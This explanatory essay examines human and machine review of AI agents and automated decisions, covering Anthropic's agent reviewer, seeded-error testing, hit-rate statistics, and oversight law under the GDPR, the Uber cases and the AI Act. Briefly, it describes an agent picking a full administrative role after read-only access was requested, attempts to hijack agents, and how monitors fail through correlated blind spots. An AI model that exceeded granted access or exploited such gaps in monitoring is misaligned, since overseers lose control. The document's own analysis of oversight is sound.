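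The case for replacing the human approver is strong where the human has stopped reading what they approve. In the August experiment, the machine reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers refused 13.6%. The reviewer has also stopped real mistakes at Anthropic. In one case, an employee asked the agent for read-only access to billing records, the agent chose a role with full administrative control, and the reviewer stopped it. Tests by an outside company provide weaker evidence. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent succeeded with the reviewer on, but only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models without it, so the reviewer could improve the result very little.

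A company might try to combine the two by having the machine decide the clear cases and a person the doubtful ones. If ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous, a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures is that both stages together would block about 48 actions, eight of them dangerous. Having a person review those 48 would be worthwhile, since one in six is dangerous.

The doubtful cases look very different. The quick filter objects to another 810 or so actions that the second stage then clears, and only about one of these is dangerous. Someone who read them all would find real trouble nearly as rarely as someone who read the original 10,000, and would probably stop paying attention for the same reasons. So it makes sense to send people what the machine blocks, but sending them everything that made it hesitate may recreate the original problem. (In Claude Code, the agent itself responds to a block,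 usually by finding a safer way to proceed or by asking the user for permission.)

The machine's own blind spots are harder to deal with. Two reviewers that each miss 17% of dangerous actions will together miss about 3% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 17% if they miss the same actions. Zhu and Cai warn of correlated failure in systems that combine several agents, and Anthropic's agent and machine reviewer both run on its own models. Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer removes one source of shared error, but if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

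A second model that reads the same documents as the first will probably accept the account number on the forged invoice too. A person may be no more attentive than either model, but she can phone the supplier. Her advantage here is access to evidence from outside the system, so a company that keeps a person for hard cases has to give her time to look for it.

A machine reviewer also cannot be held accountable for a decision, although the people who configure it can. A company that uses Anthropic's reviewer can decide which systems the reviewer treats as trusted, which actions it blocks and which exceptions it allows. People then use their judgement to write those rules instead of to decide each case, so the company should record who wrote the rules and who accepted the rate of missed errors. If an approval is required because a director has the right to decide, a program cannot replace her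 signature, however low its error rate.

Anthropic itself calls the machine reviewer "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and says that switching to it is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action. It seems right for the machine to review the thousands of routine commands that people approve without reading, and for a person with enough time to review the few that could do lasting damage.

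### Keeping the reviewer good at the job

All of these designs assume that the reviewer can still recognise a bad invoice. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who oversee agents regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also want organisations to enforce breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and divide long or high-stakes supervision into shifts. The person who approves an action shouldn't benefit from it, which would rule out the purchasing manager.

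Practice can take little time. Suppose the reviewer processes ten of her 96 daily invoices without seeing the agent's proposals, and each of those takes six minutes instead of five. She then has time for 94 invoices a day instead of 96. Her ten answers also provide an independent check on the agent. She should draw some of the ten from the routine pile, because she will otherwise forget what a normal invoice looks like. Rotation takes more resources, since the company needs at least two people who know the suppliers, and a newcomer may miss what her predecessor would have caught.

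Mitchell and colleagues didn't test their proposals, most of which come from earlier research on automation and human attention. They don't show that rotation or practice makes people better at reviewing AI agents, or how much of either is enough. They present two ideas as new: tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise, and looking for changes in the agent's writing style as the reviewer tires. They acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could use it for other purposes. Unaided practice has the best support of these measures, because Bainbridge's argument and some of the colonoscopy studies suggest that skills fade without use. A company that adopts it should still measure the result, because its effect on people who review AI agents is uncertain.

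### What a company can add to a running agent

A company can add several of these designs without changing the agent's code. Hard limits and risk scores can go in the payment program, because they need only the proposed payment and some stored facts about the supplier. A machine reviewer can go there too, but it also needs the user's request. Holding payments until five o'clock is nearly as simple, if someone identifies the emails and ledger entries that have to wait with them. Practice and rotation take staff time but no programming.

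The other designs need more rebuilding. The payment program can enforce an approved plan only if the agent writes the plan in a form that the program can compare with each payment. For the reviewer to judge first, somebody has to collect the documents she needs and build a screen that hides the agent's answer. The company that started with clerks has less to build for this, since its software already shows them the documents and only has to hide its own suggestion. Undoing a whole chain of actions requires a compensating step for each action.

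The company using the invoice agent should start with the rule on new accounts, which takes 25 minutes of the reviewer's day and covers the payments where fraud is most likely. It can add the risk score once it has enough past errors to build it from. Until then, the reviewer can choose the rest of her invoices by amount.

A robotaxi's makers have fewer easy ways to let a person change the outcome. They can limit the car's speed, but they can't delay a turn for hours or undo a collision. A remote worker may also have no time to judge the scene before seeing what the car proposes.

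## How can one tell whether review catches errors?

Suppose the invoice company has given its reviewer enough time, the right documents and the power to stop a payment. After three months, the finance director asks whether the reviewer catches bad payments, and somebody looks up her approval rate, which is 97%.

Two very different reviewers could produce that figure. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 payments that reach the reviewer are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves the other 970. An inattentive reviewer who refuses 30 payments at random also approves 970, but stops only about one bad payment on average.

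Time per case is slightly better evidence, but it can only show that a check wasn't careful. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so a very short time rules out a careful check. A long time doesn't prove that one took place, because software measures how long an invoice stays open, even when the reviewer isn't looking at it. An experienced clerk may notice a strange account number in ten seconds, while a newcomer compares amounts for five minutes and never looks at the account. Reviewers who learn that their manager watches the times can also leave each invoice open for longer.

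An audit log shows that the approval step exists and that somebody used it. The entry "approved, 14:02" looks the same whether or not the reviewer read the invoice. Written reasons give an auditor more to check, but the reviewer can paste "matches purchase order" into every entry. Zhu and Cai want people to verify an agent's success with evidence from outside the agent's own account. The same standard suits a human reviewer, since the log is largely her own account of her work. To find out which errors she catches, the company needs to test her on payments it already knows are bad.

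### Fictional threats in real luggage

A *seeded error* is a known, harmless mistake placed among real cases to see whether reviewers catch it. Schwaninger and Wales quote Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested mixing artificial signals with real ones to make radar monitors and factory inspectors more efficient. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was also a seeded-error test, but airports run such tests every day on a far larger scale.

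Airport screeners look at X-ray images of luggage and decide which bags need a search. *Threat image projection* software adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the images of some real passengers' bags, typically 1% to 4% of them. If the screener presses the alarm button, the software immediately reveals whether the threat was fictional. If the screener lets a bag with a fictional threat through, the software records a miss. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that at many airports, screeners who catch too few of these threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

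Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether screeners' scores on projected threats reflect how well they detect real ones. They compared results for almost 1.2 million projections, from 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, with 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags. Screeners who caught more projections also caught more real items, with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item for each standard deviation increase in score. Seeded errors can therefore be used to distinguish better reviewers from worse ones. But screeners found only 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the projections, so the scores overstated how well they detected real threats.

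One likely reason is that many projections look wrong. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to judge 600 of them. The screeners rated 34% as having a visible flaw or showing something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% for threats projected inside a bag. A screener who learns to spot clumsy projections will get a good score but may still miss a real gun.

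Scores can also rise because people learn the test. At the airport in Buser and colleagues' study, the average hit rate rose over the four years. The screeners may have become better at the job, or they may have recognised the pictures, since the airport was only committed to replacing a tenth of them each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest pictures when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

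Keeping a test secret can be hard. In the United States, local staff of the Transportation Security Administration ran covert tests of screeners at their own airports. In 2015 the agency hired a contractor to run the same kind of test at 40 airports, and the screeners did worse than in the local tests, according to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. Agency officials suspected that the earlier tests had not stayed covert. One small airport had struggled to find testers its screeners wouldn't recognise.

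Seeding also changes the catch rate it is meant to measure, because it makes bad cases less rare. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) describes an experiment in which people watched simulated surveillance video for two hours. They missed about 45% of the threats when there were two, but 25% when there were 25. This effect is a benefit while seeding continues, but a company that stops after a month of good results can't assume that its reviewers will keep performing as well.

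The results can show both how well reviewers perform and when they get worse. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projections after only ten minutes, and their hit rate then fell faster as the shift went on.

For the invoice company, the best seeds are copies of errors its agent has made, such as a duplicate with a new invoice number or an account with two digits changed. The payment program must recognise each seed and drop it even if the reviewer approves it, but her screen must not show that it is a test. A careful reviewer will phone the supplier about a changed account, so someone there must be expecting the call. Someone outside her department should prepare the seeds, and could occasionally email a forged invoice from outside the company, with an account that the company owns. This is closer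 to a covert test, since it checks the agent, the payment program and the reviewer together.

### How many seeded errors are enough?

Suppose the company plants 20 errors and the reviewer catches 14. Her *hit rate*, the share of bad cases that she refuses, is 70%. With so few cases, luck could have raised or lowered it a good deal. If h is the observed hit rate and n is the number of seeds, the two ends of a 95% confidence interval are approximately

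[h + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(h(1 − h)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

For 14 out of 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. A reviewer could get this result whether she misses half of all bad payments or only a sixth. If she catches 140 out of 200 seeds, her hit rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 63% to 76%, roughly a third as wide.

Comparing one reviewer with another also takes many seeds. Psychologists define a test's *reliability* as the share of variation in people's scores that comes from real differences between them rather than luck. At the airport, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, at least until most scores bunched near the top. Buser and colleagues cite a recommended minimum of 0.8 for scores that have consequences for an individual, which took 214 projections on average to reach. At two seeds a day, the invoice company would need more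 than five months to collect that many for one reviewer. Until then, it can use the results to judge the approval step but shouldn't let them affect her pay.

### Counting false alarms

A reviewer who refuses every payment has a hit rate of 100%. The company therefore also needs her *false-alarm rate*, the share of good payments that she refuses. It can count these without planting anything, because somebody eventually settles each refused payment with the supplier. (The airport had no usable false-alarm figures, because screeners also stop bags for things like large bottles of liquid.)

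Her sensitivity, the measure from the research on rare targets, is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), usually written d′. With 70% hits and 5% false alarms, d′ is 0.524 − (−1.645), or about 2.17. Someone who refuses 5% of payments at random has a hit rate and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and so scores 0. If the 70% comes from 20 seeds, d′ could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 2.7, even if the company knows the false-alarm rate exactly.

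This measure can mislead a manager who has just told reviewers to be stricter. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional screeners inspect images under normal instructions and under instructions to raise the alarm more readily. Their d′ fell in the second case, though they were the same people with the same skills. A possible explanation is that threats vary more in how obvious they are than harmless bags do, which the formula for d′ ignores. A related measure allows for it:

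d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Sterchi and colleagues recommend setting s to 0.5 and reporting d_a beside d′. Suppose that after a fraud the invoice reviewer moves from 70% hits and 5% false alarms to 80% and 15%. Her d′ drops from 2.17 to 1.88, as if she had become worse at the job, while her d_a stays at about 1.7. The recommended value of s comes from X-ray images and may not fit invoices, so the company should investigate further if only d′ falls.

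### Does the person improve the result?

A reviewer can catch errors and still leave the company worse off, because she also delays good payments and costs money. Seeded cases alone can't show whether she helps overall. The agent gets all of them wrong by design, so anyone who catches even one appears to improve on it. The company also needs ordinary cases with known answers, on which it can compare the agent alone, the reviewer alone and both together.

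Researchers have made this comparison many times. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07).

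The average conceals an important split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. They illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

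| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In both of the more recent trials of doctors described earlier, the AI alone scored higher than the doctors who used it, which fits this pattern. If AI systems keep improving, more tasks will resemble the hotel-review task than the bird task. Better interfaces may not help much, since Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect from showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence.

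Their results have limits. The experiments differed enormously from one another, and many used students or people hired online. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer and could replace a right answer with a wrong one. An invoice reviewer, however, can only approve or refuse what the agent proposes, so she can delay good payments but can't add bad ones. She can also phone the supplier, whereas someone classifying a bird has only the picture.

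Most of these experiments also measured something like accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equal. If ten of 1,000 payments are bad, a reviewer with 70% hits and 5% false alarms stops seven of them but holds about 50 good ones, so by accuracy she makes things much worse. For the company it depends on the costs. Let p be the share of bad payments, H her hit rate, F her false-alarm rate, L the average loss from a bad payment, k the cost of holding a good one, and r the cost of one review. Her value per payment is

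p × H × L − (1 − p) × F × k − r

Suppose suppliers refund most duplicates, so that the average bad payment loses the company €500. Holding a good payment costs €5 and a review costs €2.50. A reviewer who catches 70% of the bad payments prevents €3.50 of losses per payment reviewed. After subtracting €0.25 for good payments held and €2.50 for the review, the company gains about €0.75 per payment. The reviewer has to catch 55% of the bad payments to break even. If the average loss were €300, catching 70% would not cover the cost of the review.

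### Reviewers who overrule a discriminatory AI, and a fair one

An AI can also be accurate but unfair, and a law or a company may require human oversight to prevent that. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether human oversight does prevent it. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

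The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to work with no AI, a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. They told the generic group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had leaned towards women. The generic AI reversed that leaning, to the disadvantage of women. The fair AI removed it, but did not remove bias by nationality.

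These people did not rubber-stamp the AI's ratings. Even when the AI rated one applicant two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They overruled the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, yet those with an AI earned no more than those without. (The researchers did not test the AI on a separate set of applicants, so it might have done less well with new ones.) Frequent refusals are therefore as poor a sign of good oversight as frequent approvals.

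EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. An organisation that relies on reviewers to prevent it can test them with seeded pairs of cases that are identical except for the applicant's gender or nationality. If reviewers approve one version more often than the other, they are discriminating, however well they catch other errors. The professionals also told the researchers that they never learned how their decisions had turned out and wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI. Seeded cases can give them some of that feedback.

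### A test plan for the invoice reviewer

The invoice company can test its approval step at modest cost. Suppose the reviewer reads 96 payments a day.

| When | What to measure | How |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | The agent's own error rate and the average loss | A careful check of 1,000 random past payments, about ten days' work |
| Before launch | The reviewer's hit rate and false-alarm rate | A three-week trial with 60 seeded errors, four a day |
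| Every month | The same two rates, and whether her refusals stopped the money | Two seeded errors a day, with results pooled over three months |
| Every month | Errors that nobody thought to seed | A second person's check of 50 random payments that she approved |
| After a new model, or a rise of a fifth in volume | Everything in the trial before launch | 60 new seeds, including mistakes typical of the new version |

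Half of the 60 seeds in each trial should appear without the agent's proposal. If she catches far more of those than of the others, seeing the proposal is probably distorting her judgement. The company should also track what finally happens after each refusal, because a purchasing manager may be overruling her. The monthly check of 50 approved payments will usually find nothing, but it covers 600 a year and is the only part of the plan that can reveal a new kind of mistake.

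The company should write down the lowest acceptable hit rate before it sees any results. With the costs above, that is 55%. If she catches 42 of the 60 seeds, the interval is about 57% to 80%, and the step has earned its place. If she catches 20, the interval is about 23% to 46%, and the company should redesign the step. Anything in between calls for more seeds. Since seeded errors tend to be easier than real ones, a result only just above the line deserves some suspicion. (Where a mistake costs somebody their benefits or their health, the minimum can't come from a calculation of the company's costs alone.)

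The pattern of the misses suggests what to redesign. If she mostly misses changed accounts, her screen may lack the supplier's file. If she misses more late in the day, she needs breaks or fewer payments to review. The company then repeats the three-week trial. If the second result is also below the minimum, the company should stop relying on the review step. In a policy brief on human oversight, Walter (2023) defends the general rule that organisations should use human overseers only in cases where they have proved effective.

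If the company removes the review step, it can reasonably let the agent alone pay small invoices from old suppliers, where errors cost little. For payments to new accounts, a failed test means that neither the agent nor the reviewer can be trusted as things stand, so the company should take those payments away from the agent until it has a better safeguard, such as a mandatory phone call. A director's signature may still be necessary for accountability, even if it rarely changes anything, as a software executive argues in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*. The company should then record accountability as the signature's purpose and stop counting it as protection against fraud.

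## What do laws require of the person who reviews?

The invoice company can decide whether to test its reviewer, or whether to have one at all, because laws on human review mostly protect individuals and a payment to a printing firm is between two businesses. That changes if the company also lets software reject job applicants. Suppose its offices in Europe and California have used a program bought from a vendor to do this for a year. A thousand people apply each month, the program rejects 700 of them, and nobody in the personnel department reads those applications.

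### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives recruiting without human intervention as an example. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

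The company can therefore involve a person at one of two points. If a reviewer takes a real part in each rejection, the decision is no longer solely automated and the restriction doesn't apply. If one of the exceptions applies, the software can keep deciding alone, with a person hearing objections afterwards.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that when a law covers only "solely" automated decisions, any nominal human involvement is enough to avoid it, so such laws may encourage organisations to add a rubber stamp. The EU's data protection regulators tried to prevent this in guidelines finished in 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from the Spanish regulator AEPD, explains that under these guidelines oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority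 and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines add that a company can't escape Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. If its staff routinely apply the software's result without influencing it, the decision still counts as solely automated.

A personnel officer who confirms the month's 700 rejections in one afternoon, at about 20 seconds each, would therefore probably not change their legal status. Spending five minutes on each would take her 58 hours a month. The guidelines set no minimum time, so the company can't be sure how much would be enough.

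The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has also ruled on decisions in which a person relies heavily on a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a woman a poor score, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the lender made the decision. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, since the lender often can't explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to. So a vendor of hiring software can't assume that its scores fall outside Article 22 just because a recruiter makes the final decision. The court didn't specify how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on a score.

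Green notes that the EU and British regulators also treat very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that a decision is solely automated. As with the payment agent, a high approval rate proves little if the software is usually right, and a regulator who objected to a high rate would encourage reviewers to overrule correct decisions.

### Uber's reviewers in court

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's human review was meaningful in a case brought by four drivers. Uber had closed the drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. The company said that a specialised team investigated each warning under internal protocols, and that two team members had to agree before an account was closed. As described, this procedure is better than the ones many organisations have. The law firm De Clercq reports that the district court accepted it as meaningful human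 intervention.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that, for three of the four drivers, Uber had not shown that its human review was much more than a "purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers whose member advised the drivers' lawyer. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the review team worked in Kraków, and that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver after the first warning and then decided. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that the fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made human intervention plausible enough.

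Uber described the same procedure for all four drivers, so the difference was the evidence that a person had done something that could have changed the result. A company that adds review to its hiring software should therefore record what the reviewer read, whether she contacted the applicant and how often she overruled the program. An interview is only modest evidence, though, because an interviewer who had already decided to close the account could also have held one.

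The court also ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions. When Uber failed to comply, a district court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, published by ADCU, the union that supported the drivers. But Metikoš (2023) points out in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the judgments, that the court limited the right to an explanation to solely automated decisions. A company with proper human review therefore avoids both the restriction on such decisions and the duty to explain, even if its software had a crucial influence. The Austrian regulator had read the same provision more broadly in 2020, and Metikoš hopes that its reading will prevail. The EU's AI Act has since created a separate right to an explanation for many decisions based on high-risk systems.

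In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million over driver deactivations in Europe between 2018 and 2022, in which it found no human review. The French regulator, CNIL, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The fine covers temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. Uber plans to appeal. It says that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

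If the fine stands, a company can't rely on later review when the first automatic step already causes people to lose income. Adding a reviewer also wouldn't resolve past decisions. The fine concerns decisions that were four to eight years old, and the hiring program has already rejected 8,400 people.

Some automated decisions have to be made too quickly for a person to review them. In a class action whose claims appear on Rechtspraak, the Dutch courts' website, a foundation argues that Uber also breaches Article 22 when its software sets a driver's pay for a trip and chooses who is offered it. In the 2023 cases that Metikoš describes, drivers had asked how Uber assigns trips and calculates fares, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated both as automated decisions. The foundation also argues that none of the exceptions in Article 22 covers them. If the foundation won, an approval step would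 hardly help Uber, because passengers won't wait while somebody reviews which driver to send. Uber would need a different way to allocate trips.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would no longer treat automated decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. A draft compromise among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. The existing Article 22 applies until those talks finish.

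### The EU AI Act

The AI Act addresses human review through the design of the system. It divides duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, including software that filters job applications, assesses creditworthiness or decides on welfare benefits.

Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people in charge must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate:

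- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- interpret its output correctly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

The deployer's part is in Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

In most cases, the law does not require a person to approve each decision. A person on the loop can be enough for the AI Act, although Article 22 of the GDPR may still require more. The exception is software that identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless the law on policing or border control makes an exemption. Separate checks keep the second person from anchoring on the first one's answer.

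The Act doesn't define when review becomes nominal. A reviewer with 20 seconds per application arguably lacks the "necessary support", but the Act sets no minimum time and no minimum share of errors that she must catch. The provision on automation bias requires even less. It concerns only awareness of the bias, and the trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that awareness doesn't remove it.

If the vendor didn't build for oversight, the company can still add the part that depends on people. It can hire a qualified reviewer, give her the right to overrule the program, and hold every rejection letter until she has read the application. It can't easily make the program show why it gave somebody a low score, or supply the vendor's test results. Article 14 requires the provider, before the system goes on sale, to build oversight measures into it where technically feasible or to identify measures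 for the deployer to carry out. If the vendor did neither, the product doesn't comply, even if the company adds a reviewer.

The company could change the program itself, but a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, with all of a provider's duties. These include technical documentation and a formal assessment that the system complies. A modification is substantial if the original assessment didn't foresee it and it affects compliance. On a literal reading, that includes a change that puts missing oversight in. Holding the letters back outside the program looks safer, because the program stays as it was. (A company that built its hiring software itself is already the provider and can't point to anybody else.)

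These duties do not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm NautaDutilh's *The Digital Omnibus*, the amendment kept the Act's basic structure but replaced a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support them in learning about it.

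The Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date until someone significantly changes their design, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The cut-off was originally the day the duties were due to start, and the Commission proposed moving both dates together. The exemption could discourage companies from adding human oversight to existing systems. They may worry that rebuilding a system around a human reviewer counts as a significant change and would make it subject to the whole Act.

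### The United Kingdom and California

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since relaxed it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, which puts the regulators' idea into statute. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but it requires considering, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. A minister can add detail by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, had earlier written that Article 22 still applies to a decision a human has merely "rubber-stamped". The ICO placed its guidance under review after the Act became law, according to its *What if Article 22 doesn’t apply to our processing?*

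A British company may now make most significant decisions without human involvement, unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. If the hiring company moved to London and 5% of its 700 rejected applicants a month objected, a reviewer would have 35 cases. At five minutes each, these would take under three hours a month, compared with 58 hours to review all 700 rejections.

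No one would ever read the other 665 applications. Green criticises this kind of right because people may lack the knowledge or means to use it, and because they can use it only after they have been harmed. The company may have filled the post by the time anyone reads an applicant's objection.

California has the most specific definition of the laws described here. Its privacy agency's rules on automated decision technology cover programs that replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it, in areas such as hiring, lending, housing and healthcare. A program substantially replaces people if a business uses its output to decide without *human involvement*, which exists only if the reviewer

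- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

A reviewer who looks only at the program's score fails the second condition, however senior she is. The Michigan staff who worked from the same averaged wages as the computer would have had trouble with it too. (Michigan's own law now demands an independent decision as well.)

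If a company's reviewer meets all three conditions, the rules on automated decisions don't apply to the program. Otherwise the company must tell people before it uses the program on them, explain its decisions on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. For example, it doesn't have to offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An earlier draft also covered programs that substantially help a person decide, but the agency removed that provision. An applicant therefore has no claim under these rules if a conscientious recruiter rejected them because the recruiter relied on an inaccurate score.

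California doesn't exempt old systems, but it gives businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. The hiring company could add real review or, probably at lower cost, send the notices and offer an appeal. As in Europe, nobody has to show that the reviewer catches mistakes.

### Human judgement over weapons

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each target. The department has resisted a fixed rule, arguing that the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation.

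Most of the directive concerns what happens before use. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, and senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them. Some defensive weapons, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, don't need this senior review. A weapon already in service must be tested again after its software changes. The directive contains little about people who review in name only, because it doesn't depend on them.

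Critics of this approach, including Human Rights Watch, want *meaningful human control* over the use of force, and they doubt that approving a weapon can replace controlling its use. Suppose the army has approved a drone that finds and destroys mobile radars. An officer sends it into an area 20 kilometres across for two hours. Defenders of the American standard would say she has exercised judgement, because she chose the place, the time and the type of target. She also has test results, and may learn more from those than she would from a blurred picture with ten seconds to decide. The market access rule is similar, since brokers set limits in advance and nobody approves each order.

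But testing how often the drone confuses a radar with something else can't show that an ambulance has just parked beside this one. The law of war requires those who decide on an attack to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and both can change within two hours. Approval in advance is more convincing for a weapon that fires only at incoming missiles over open sea for a few minutes than for one that searches a town all day, because the officer can foresee nearly everything the first weapon will meet. "Meaningful human control" is not a precise standard either. Green cites work by Crootof that found no consensus on what it entails.

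### Green's objection

Green, of the University of Michigan, collected 41 laws, official guidelines and other documents on how people should oversee algorithms used by governments, and sorted them by the kind of oversight they prescribe.

| What the policy asks for | Number of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No significant decision made solely by a machine, or safeguards where one is | 20 | Article 22 of the GDPR |
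| Human discretion in the decision | 14 | Canada's rules for federal agencies |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green mainly argues that people can't do what any of these policies ask. A ban on solely automated decisions misses most of the controversial cases, because a person usually makes the final decision in courts and welfare offices already. Discretion helps only if people overrule the algorithm when it is wrong, and in the studies Green reviews, they mostly overruled it at the wrong times. London police overestimated by a factor of three how often a facial recognition system's matches were correct. American judges often detained defendants who were recommended for release based on a risk score, and were harsher to Black defendants than to white ones with the same score.

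None of the policies that asked for "meaningful" involvement defined the term. Green found three common elements: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands it, and considers all the relevant information. He argues that letting reviewers disagree often makes decisions worse, that explanations can increase trust in wrong answers, and that training doesn't stop people from relying too much on the algorithm.

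Green's second claim is that these policies do harm by making faulty systems acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to see a risk score at sentencing if they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to justify any changes it does cause.

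Having a person in charge also shifts blame away from whoever bought the system. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, their chief blamed the investigation rather than the technology, even though he had put the system's error rate at 96%.

Green wants an agency to justify the whole arrangement of algorithm and human reviewer before using it for high-stakes decisions, rather than remove the human and let the algorithm decide. The agency should first ask whether the use is acceptable, since better review doesn't make up for a system that violates people's rights. If it is, the agency should consider how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm can largely decide alone where little judgement is needed, but an untrustworthy one should have no part in a decision that needs a lot of it.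 In the mixed cases people should go on deciding, and the algorithm may help only if rigorous research shows that it improves their decisions.

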